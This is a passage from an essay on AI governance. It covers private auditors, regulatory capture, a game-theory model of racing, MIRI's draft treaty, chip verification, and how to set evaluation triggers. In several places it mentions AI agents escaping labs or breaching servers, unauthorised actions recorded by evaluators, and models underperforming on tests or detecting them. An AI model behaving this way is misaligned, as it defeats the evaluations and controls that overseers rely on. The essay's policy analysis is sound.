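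Private regulators could attract money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times CAISI's annual allocation. They could also change their methods without waiting for a new statute. But the government would need to hold them to a measurable outcome, and a target for rare catastrophes is nearly useless because a private regulator could let a serious danger through and still go years without an incident.

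Credit-rating agencies show how this can go wrong. American regulators approved certain agencies and wrote their ratings into the rules on what banks and funds could hold. The banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agency that rated them. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea, and issuers still choose.

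AI developers would have even more leverage over auditors, because there are so few developers. An auditor with two frontier developers as clients could lose half its income by offending one.

But better rules can make private auditors more honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Normally, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit whatever the true level. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

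Anthropic's proposals for evaluators include random assignment and a common fund. The repeat measurements are harder to copy for AI, because someone has to be able to rerun a share of the auditor's tests with the same access and enough computing power. Licensing could let CAISI manage with fewer experts, but it would still need some very good ones.

### Supervisors that use AI

Regulators could also use AI to help their staff do more. An agency that can read only 200 of the 1,000 filings it receives each week could have an AI tool flag the 150 most suspicious. Staff could read those along with 50 chosen at random from the other 850. If 2% of the unflagged filings were faulty, the random sample would have a 64% chance of catching at least one in a given week and a 98% chance over four weeks. Catching one would show the agency that its tool was missing some cases, though most of the faulty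 filings the tool missed would still get through.

The best AI tools come from the companies that CAISI would supervise. METR analysed Anthropic's data with AI that Anthropic supplied free. Britain is spending £100 million on a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for their models. The conflict of interest is modest because the laboratory studies pathogens rather than the companies' models. It would be serious if the AI Security Institute depended on these companies for the tools it used to test their models.

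A supplier might learn from an agency's questions what the agency was investigating. It could change or withdraw the tool, and the government's dispute with Anthropic in February showed how abruptly agencies can lose a model. A tool may also miss the same problems as its maker's other products. An agency could test for some of these risks by planting 100 known violations in mock records from each of two developers. If one developer's tool found 90 of the violations in its rival's records but only 65 of those in its maker's, the agency should use a different tool on that maker.

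The simplest precaution is for regulators to examine each developer with a competitor's model, run on the government's own computers. An open-weight model would avoid dependence on any supplier. Such models are some months behind the frontier, but that matters less for reading documents than for testing the newest systems.

### Expertise and capture

Most of the people best qualified to examine a frontier developer have worked for one. Jade Leung, the technology chief of Britain's AISI, previously led a governance team at OpenAI, and the institute also lists leaders from Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Other countries are copying the institute, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

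A company rarely needs to bribe officials to capture a regulator. Officials may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, because their friends work there, or because they learned from it what counts as normal. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But the prospect of a private job can also make officials work harder. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show how good they were.

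The usual reply to worries about capture is that an independent regulator who doesn't understand the technology can't constrain the companies. An official who can't tell a good test from a bad one has to accept the company's account of it, with much the same result as capture. The two agencies' recent records support this reply. The British institute, which employs many former OpenAI and Google staff, has published embarrassing findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including the 19 unauthorised actions it recorded in July, while CAISI now says little publicly.

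CAISI may be more at risk of capture by politicians than by companies. According to an AP story carried by ABC News, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money and attention, as some hope, but also let the White House alter or mute findings that displease the industry, as critics fear. A law requiring CAISI to publish its findings by a set date, with only narrow exceptions for security, would make interference easier to see.

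Waiting periods are the standard protection against officials being swayed by the prospect of a later job. American law already bars senior examiners of large banks from working for those banks for a year after they leave. Because AI changes quickly, a year's wait would make an official's inside knowledge much less valuable to a developer, but it would also make the official's skills out of date, which could put good people off joining. The government could pay departing officials during the wait. If 20 people left each year on salaries of $200,000, that would cost $4 million, which is a twentieth of an $80 million budget but two-fifths of what CAISI gets now.

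## Agreements between countries and how to verify them

An agency can inspect only the developers that its government can reach. Even with the staff and legal powers it lacks, CAISI might hold back a dangerous American model only for a Chinese developer to release a similar one a few months later. A government that restrains its own developers also risks giving a rival the lead. An agreement between countries could solve both problems, but only if each side can check that the other is complying.

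### Why countries may race when both prefer restraint

Suppose that countries A and B each decide whether to restrain AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 10. If one races alone, it gains a lead worth 20 and the other gets nothing. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gets 10. But racing also risks a catastrophe that would cost each country 100. Both governments put that risk at 4% if one country races and 6% if both do, so they subtract 4 or 6. The table gives A's result first:

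| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | −4, 16 |
| A races | 16, −4 | 4, 4 |

Two countries deciding whether to race face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. It gets 16 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 4 instead of −4 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 each, although both would have preferred the 10 they would each get if both held back.

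A promise of restraint doesn't help, because a country gets 6 more by breaking it than by keeping it. Verification can remove that advantage. Suppose inspectors have a probability v of catching a secret race early enough for the other country to start racing too. A country that cheats gets 4 if it is caught and 16 if it isn't, so cheating is worth 16 − 12v on average. That is less than the 10 it gets from keeping the promise if v is above one half. Inspectors can therefore miss almost half of all cheating and still deter it, but detection doesn't help if the cheating country has already won the race.

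A higher estimate of the danger also changes each country's best choice. If the risks are 12% and 18%, a country that races alone gets 8 and the other gets −12, while both get −8 if both race. A now prefers to restrain if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. A should restrain if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. Neither country wants to cheat any more if it expects the other to restrain, so inspections only have to reassure each that the other will. If the risks are above 20% and 30%, restraint is better whatever the other country does.

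The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If A believes the higher figures and B believes the lower ones, B will race, and A will race because it expects B to. Persuading B's scientists could then do as much good as sending inspectors. The model leaves out leaders who care mainly about staying ahead of a rival. They would value the lead at more than 20 and race at higher levels of risk.

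### What countries can settle on their own

A country can decide on its own to let people appeal when an AI system refuses them a benefit, or to make banks keep their AI agents' logs. Like most rules on how people use AI, these work much the same whatever other countries do.

Countries need to agree on limits on development because a catastrophe in one country would harm others too. They also need to agree on security for model weights, the trained parameters, since a thief will steal them from whichever country guards them worst. Countries also need to warn each other about serious incidents. If an agent escapes from a laboratory in one country and starts breaking into servers in another, the second country needs to know within hours.

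Services sold across borders make this distinction less clear. A hospital in Kenya might use a model that a company trained in California and runs in Ireland. Kenya can tell the hospital when a doctor must check the model's answers, but it can't examine how the company trained the model. A large market can demand more in return for access, as the EU does with its powers over foreign developers, but a developer might leave a small market rather than comply.

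If country A bans large training runs, a company there can still rent chips in country B and control them from its office in A. The ban then has very little effect unless B checks who is renting the chips.

### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that might last for decades. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train more capable general ones. MIRI's *Summary* gives the limits:

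| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are very strict. California's safety law applies to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training altogether. By 2025, about 30 models had already been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit.

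The limit on chips makes the limits on training harder to break. Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 16 would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so an owner just within the chip limit could hardly carry out a banned training run from scratch. But the same cluster would pass 10^22 in two weeks, and could break the limit on further training within five months.

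Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would then track new ones, which is easier because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. Finally, inspectors would check what the chips in each monitored facility were doing.

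A laboratory that wanted to do a medium-sized training run would report its code, data and expected compute to a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The agency would monitor it and could pause it. To protect commercial secrets, the agency's staff would read the data inside the laboratory's own secure building.

The agreement would also ban or control research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training over many sites. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

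An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by unanimous vote. It could veto the agency's decisions, although the agency's head could change a threshold for 30 days in an emergency. Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects. A country would have to give a year's notice before leaving.

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a separate draft treaty with a more conventional agency. Under Article III, every member country has one vote in a general conference. A 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, approves challenge inspections by majority. Other members could outvote China or the United States, which makes the inspections more credible but makes the two countries less likely to sign.

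Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that new capabilities or development methods could weaken it. They also say the political will does not exist. Their July 2026 version repeats these warnings. They accept that the world would give up real benefits, that the United States would lose its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets.

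### Training that needs less compute every year

The amount of compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a training run that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. Sixteen unmonitored chips that would have needed four years for the original run could then train an equally capable model in less than three weeks.

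Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and don't think it would be right, so they want to restrict research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

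The research ban looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Interviewing experts works only as long as experts do the research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already speeds up a good deal of it. Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips and an open-weight model could have the model work on better training methods, leaving inspectors no researcher to interview. Scher and colleagues concede that once AI can automate much of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people run existing models. This would be more invasive, and their draft focuses on training. Governments that wanted to adopt the draft now would probably have to rewrite this part first.

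### Chips that inspectors don't find

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Suppose the world has ten million H100 equivalents and inspectors find 99.9% of them. The other 10,000 could reach the 10^24 limit in a little over two days, or California's 10^26 threshold in less than eight months. They would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford. They would use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes or one large factory, so their electricity use alone would not reveal them.

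The record of nuclear inspections is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s. It learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments then gave the agency broader powers to look for undeclared sites.

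Tracking chips is difficult even for the country that sells them. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and later checked Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police. The case was still open in November 2026. A treaty with challenge inspections might have produced an answer in weeks if China had let the inspectors in.

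Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. If sales records, electricity data, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a hidden site within a year, the chance that at least one does is 83%, well above the one half needed to deter cheating in the earlier example. The chance would be lower in practice because a state that hides a data centre will try to defeat all five methods together. Inspectors would also have to find the site during construction, since the training run itself might take only days.

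### Enforcement and surveillance

Because the Executive Council decides unanimously, it can never rule against the United States or China. If American intelligence found a secret Chinese data centre, the United States could publish the evidence, impose sanctions or leave the agreement, but it could do all of these without the Council. The real penalty for either country if it cheats is that the other starts racing again. The payoff table suggests that this can be enough to deter cheating, but only if the other country finds out before the cheater has won.

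Members could use trade restrictions and visa bans against other countries and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. MIRI would require them to have credible evidence, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the activity ends. Governments can still be badly wrong about which evidence is credible. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it no longer had. Mistakes may be easier to make with data centres, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a video service.

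A country could also leave the agreement openly. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. A country that expelled inspectors from data centres with a million chips could do a training run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold, in about three weeks. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it so that people could keep using AI. Keeping the chips and factories makes the agreement much easier to accept, but leaves almost no time to respond if a country breaks it.

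A government could also use its monitoring powers against its critics, since it would keep a list of AI researchers, interview them about their work and control every large cluster of chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company could build a superintelligence that obeys between one and ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

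The comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon and its makers will be able to control it. If either assumption is wrong, a country accepts definite surveillance to prevent a dictatorship that might never have happened. The agreement might still be worthwhile because of the other dangers it addresses. A country could limit the surveillance by keeping records only of chips and training runs, requiring a court's permission to question a researcher, and letting the powers expire unless its legislature renews them.

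### An agency, a joint project or a network

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. An international authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits, and restrict how the developer released the system. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a much less demanding "simple framework" built around a US-led forum.

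Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, object that Altman's proposal leaves out the United Nations. Both were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build up their regulators, and give countries a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Willing countries could start it without waiting for the United States or China, though Chesterman and Hall say both will be indispensable in the long run.

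This agency would be much easier to set up than MIRI's, but it could not stop a race, because it would have no power to detect or punish cheating. It could still improve the estimates of danger that countries use to decide whether to race. It could also gain stronger powers later, as the IAEA did. The IAEA was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the job of checking that most countries had no nuclear weapons programme.

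In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that democracies build AGI together. He models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training frontier AI models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

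The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the system or whether to release its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but every founder would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, to prevent the United States from taking over.

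MacAskill thinks a single project could slow down at dangerous moments because it would have no close rival, and that no one country would control the result. He is tentative about the plan and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. The plan's most serious weakness is how it treats China. MacAskill would invite China to invest but not to become a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. If China stayed out, it would face a stronger opponent and might race harder. The project would also make dangerous systems arrive sooner, since it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts this in return for more control.

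Governments can also cooperate without creating a new body. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which grew out of the national AI safety institutes, is developing shared approaches to testing. If its members agree on how to test a model's hacking ability, Singapore can rely on a British result instead of repeating the test. This kind of cooperation costs little and needs no treaty. But China was not among the network's founding members in 2024, and the institutes mostly see only what developers choose to show them.

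### Where the nuclear comparison holds

AI chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways that are useful for verification. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors can count them and use cameras to monitor the places that hold them. Nuclear treaties also show that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept inspections when both fear having no agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement could offer access to safe models in the same way.

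The comparison fails in other respects. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, while the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A thief can copy a model's weights onto a few disks and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Instruments around the world detect underground nuclear explosions, but a training run produces no such signal. Hospitals and shops have everyday uses for AI but not for weapons-grade plutonium, so a ban on the plutonium doesn't affect them.

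After August 1945, governments also knew what a nuclear bomb could do, but they still disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous. In the payoff table, that disagreement alone can cause a race.

### Talks and trade controls in 2026

The UN has started to work on that disagreement. On July 1, its scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on the technology's abilities, opportunities and risks. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that scientists can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

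A few days later, governments, companies and researchers met for two days in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). These meetings can't bind anyone. Climate policy gives a fair idea of what to expect. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990 and countries signed a convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

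In September, China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

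The incident channel is the most practical result so far, because both countries gain from a warning even if they keep racing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a clear threshold, each side can decide that its own accidents aren't serious enough to report. An attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would be a good test case for the rules.

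Trump and Xi agreed at another meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither country has an obvious way to verify the new commitment. An officer who approves an AI system's target with one click is "involved", and an inspector who later examined the system could not tell how carefully the officer had considered the target.

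The Shenzhen meeting also showed that a treaty is far away. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China's foreign ministry says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

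Meanwhile, the United States is tightening its export controls. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip China can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence. On November 16, the Commerce Department extended the controls to rented computing power. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because the department sees a higher risk that the chips will end up elsewhere.

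Export controls could help a future treaty because they create records of where chips are and who uses them. But they also give China a reason to make its own chips. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If China catches up, inspectors will no longer be able to track most of the world's AI chips through Nvidia and TSMC and will depend much more on China's cooperation.

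### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer and take no part in the talks between the two countries that matter most. A catastrophe, job losses or a fault in a model their hospitals use would still affect them. Chesterman and Hall expect many of them to import rules and tools without having a say in making them. Malaysia and Brazil already experienced this in 2026, when the United States changed the terms on which they can buy chips.

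Under MIRI's draft, these countries would have to accept limits that the United States and China set, and could face sanctions if they refused. But the separate draft with the 15-seat council would give each of them a vote in the general conference and a chance of being elected to the council.

MacAskill's project would give money but hardly any power to countries that stop training frontier models. It would reserve 10% of its shares for them, half divided equally and half by population. If 185 countries qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion a year, each would receive about $270 million plus about $7 per inhabitant. That comes to about $277 a person in a country of one million people and less than $10 a person in a country of 100 million. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so most countries that stopped training would have to rely on the founders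 to keep paying.

The Netherlands has leverage because it has ASML, and Malaysia has leverage because it hosts data centres that Chinese companies want to use. Chesterman and Hall think that middle powers such as India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states could build an agency's first coalition.

Countries with no other leverage could still buy AI models together. If 40 of them agreed that their hospitals would use only models with a published evaluation, a developer would find it much harder to walk away than if one country asked alone. The developer might then offer a large discount to the first country that dropped the condition, so the 40 would need a way to check each other's contracts.

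## Whether the rules can be written before the systems exist

About a year after MIRI published its draft treaty, AI's growing role in research had made part of it outdated. Any rules for superintelligence written before it exists could become outdated in the same way. But if the rules are written later, banks, hospitals and armies may already depend on the systems the rules should have shaped.

### The Collingridge dilemma

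David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, wrote in a 1980 book that early in a technology's life, a government can easily change how it develops but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his description of the later stage, when the harms are clear but "control has become costly and slow".

Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency. The company wanted policies that kept options open and produced evidence, such as disclosure laws, export controls on chips and data on jobs. Lawmakers could then write narrow rules for whichever risks turned out to be real. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's lawmakers to cut back the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. By June 2026 it was proposing such powers, and Amodei worried that governments'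 first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

The plan was reasonable, but it left very little time for learning. California's transparency law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Officials found out what Mythos could do mainly because Anthropic chose to tell them. Control had also become slower, as Collingridge would have expected. For example, when the US military decided to stop using Claude, it gave itself six months to do so.

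### Exhaust fumes and reactors

Governments have often handled the dilemma better than Collingridge feared. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on about forty years of safety and environmental regulation, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new type of factory still emits known chemicals, so regulators can limit those emissions before they understand the factory. Regulators often act late, as they did with car exhaust, but they tend to catch up.

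Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example of an uncontrollable technology. According to the article, the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will eventually cause about 4,000 deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The article attributes nuclear power's relative safety to layers of backup systems, the small number of plants, their competent operators, and a fear of accidents that made strict rules acceptable.

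Regulation has gone worst where a technology's abilities were broad and loosely defined, or where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology. AI agents that lend, bargain and give advice fit both descriptions. Training a frontier model is more like running a nuclear reactor, because only a few companies do it, in data centres that officials can find. Early rules for developers therefore have a better chance of working than early rules for everyone who uses AI. But reactor operators learned from many small failures, and an AI system that hid its misalignment might not produce any small failures to learn from.

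### What the first AI rules missed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, and the Commission predicted fairly well which uses would matter, including hiring, credit and public benefits. But the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and negotiators added a chapter on such models before reaching a deal in December 2023.

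The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which nobody had planned in 2021, took effect on time in August 2026. But the duties for high-risk uses, the core of the original proposal, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The Commission had foreseen the harms but not the technology, or how long it would take to turn the duties into instructions engineers could follow.

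California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down and to report some safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted on its own and raised the risk of a catastrophe. Both requirements look farsighted now that OpenAI's agents have breached Hugging Face.

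Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill didn't account for where people used a model. The first objection soon looked strong. That same month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A limit on training compute doesn't count that use. In December, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which performed nearly as well as the leading models after about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, a thirtieth of the limit in California's bill.

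Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the part of the earlier bill that had aged worst. It dropped the shutdown duty, which members of Congress revived in their own bill in 2026. SB 53 also made the threshold harder to correct, because a state agency can only recommend changes to the legislature each year, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the threshold itself from 2027.

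The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is easier to correct. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk by default, but the Commission can add a model trained with less compute if it is capable enough. But the Act didn't make clear when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. In July 2025 the Commission suggested a cut-off of one third of the compute used to train the original.

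Companies can revise their safety policies much faster than a legislature can revise a law. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic anticipated that models might help people make biological weapons, and it promised to pause training if safety measures fell behind. In May 2025 it turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give such help. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping while its rivals continued would not make anyone safer. Anthropic had foreseen the danger of biological weapons but misjudged how competitors and governments would respond to it.

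In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Five months later, Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about much the same technology and added harmful manipulation to its own list.

According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI, OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest rating in its framework. Soon afterwards the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses whether its models reach such thresholds. If the report is right, OpenAI did this despite having made a promise about the results of those assessments.

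### Rules that expect to be wrong

In all these cases, the lists of harms aged better than the definitions and the numbers. One response is to write the harm into the law and make everything else easy to change. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's work, reports that Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because most techniques have both good and bad uses, and would focus on capabilities instead. A duty that begins when a model can break into a defended network would still apply if developers switched to a different type of model.

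An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two, which lapsed in March 2020 because Congress could not agree on another renewal. Opponents of a law with an expiry date can end it just by blocking its renewal. Expiry dates therefore suit powers that a government might abuse, such as the power to question AI researchers, but a duty to test models should continue until legislators replace it.

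A legislature can also delegate the details to an agency. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time. By comparison, the AI Act took more than three years to pass. Delegation has become harder in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to spell out which definitions an agency may change.

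Governments can hold some powers in reserve. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. No government has used this power, even during the Covid pandemic. A similar law for AI could let officials stop a training run for 30 days if two independent evaluators found an immediate danger.

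A reserve power imposes very little burden until somebody uses it. But officials who have never used one may hesitate too long, and a vindictive government could use it against a company it disliked. The US government's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the danger of misuse is real, so any such power would need quick review by a judge.

### One trigger, from score to duty

Suppose a law aims to control models that can break into defended networks. Evaluators keep a secret set of 100 test networks, and experts consider a model dangerous once it can break into 50. A developer whose model reaches that threshold must tell the regulator within three days. It then has two months to store the weights more securely and restrict the model to vetted users.

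Setting the trigger at 50 would be a mistake, because models keep improving between tests and while the developer is still complying. If a model scores just below the trigger in one test, nobody will notice it crossing until the next. To have the safeguards in place by the time the score reaches 50, the law needs

trigger = 50 − pace × (time between tests + time to comply)

| Improvement per month | Time between tests | Time to comply | Trigger |
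|---|---|---|---|
| 5 networks | 6 months | 2 months | 10 |
| 5 networks | 1 month | 2 months | 35 |
| 10 networks | 1 month | 2 months | 20 |
| 10 networks | 6 months | 2 months | None low enough |

With a test every six months, a law that barely works at today's pace of progress fails completely if that pace doubles. Lowering the trigger to 10 or 20 would also cover many harmless models. Preparation helps more than lowering the trigger. If developers had to build the safeguards in advance and could switch them on within a day, monthly tests would allow a trigger of about 40 even at the faster pace.

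Developers could also game the score by limiting the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts on each network will break into about 30 of the 100 with one attempt at each, and about 83 with five independent attempts at each. A developer that reported the first result would stay below a trigger of 35, although a patient criminal could use the model to break into most of the networks. The law therefore has to let evaluators choose the number of attempts. Evaluators should also look for signs that a model is performing below its ability, either because its developer trained it to or because it detects the test.

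Another remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the duty applies unless the developer shows that the model is below the trigger. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Claude Opus 4. Safeguards then stay on if a test is late or inconclusive, which gives the developer a reason to test early and well. But some harmless models would stay restricted until somebody had time to clear them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a trigger for the whole of society. People could agree now to treat an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress driven by AI that does AI research, as having begun once AI has automated 50% of machine-learning researchers' work. Without an agreed threshold, each step might look too small to justify a response. The idea is good, but the developers hold the records needed to tell whether the threshold has been met, and they could argue for months about what counts as half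 of a researcher's work.

### What no program can decide about every other program

A law could demand proof of safety instead of a test score. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; final journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no general method for providing such a proof can exist. They rely on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

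Suppose a program, Harm, could always determine whether running another program would hurt people. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something that hurts people. Because the new program would hurt people only if T stops, Harm could be used to determine whether T stops on I. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

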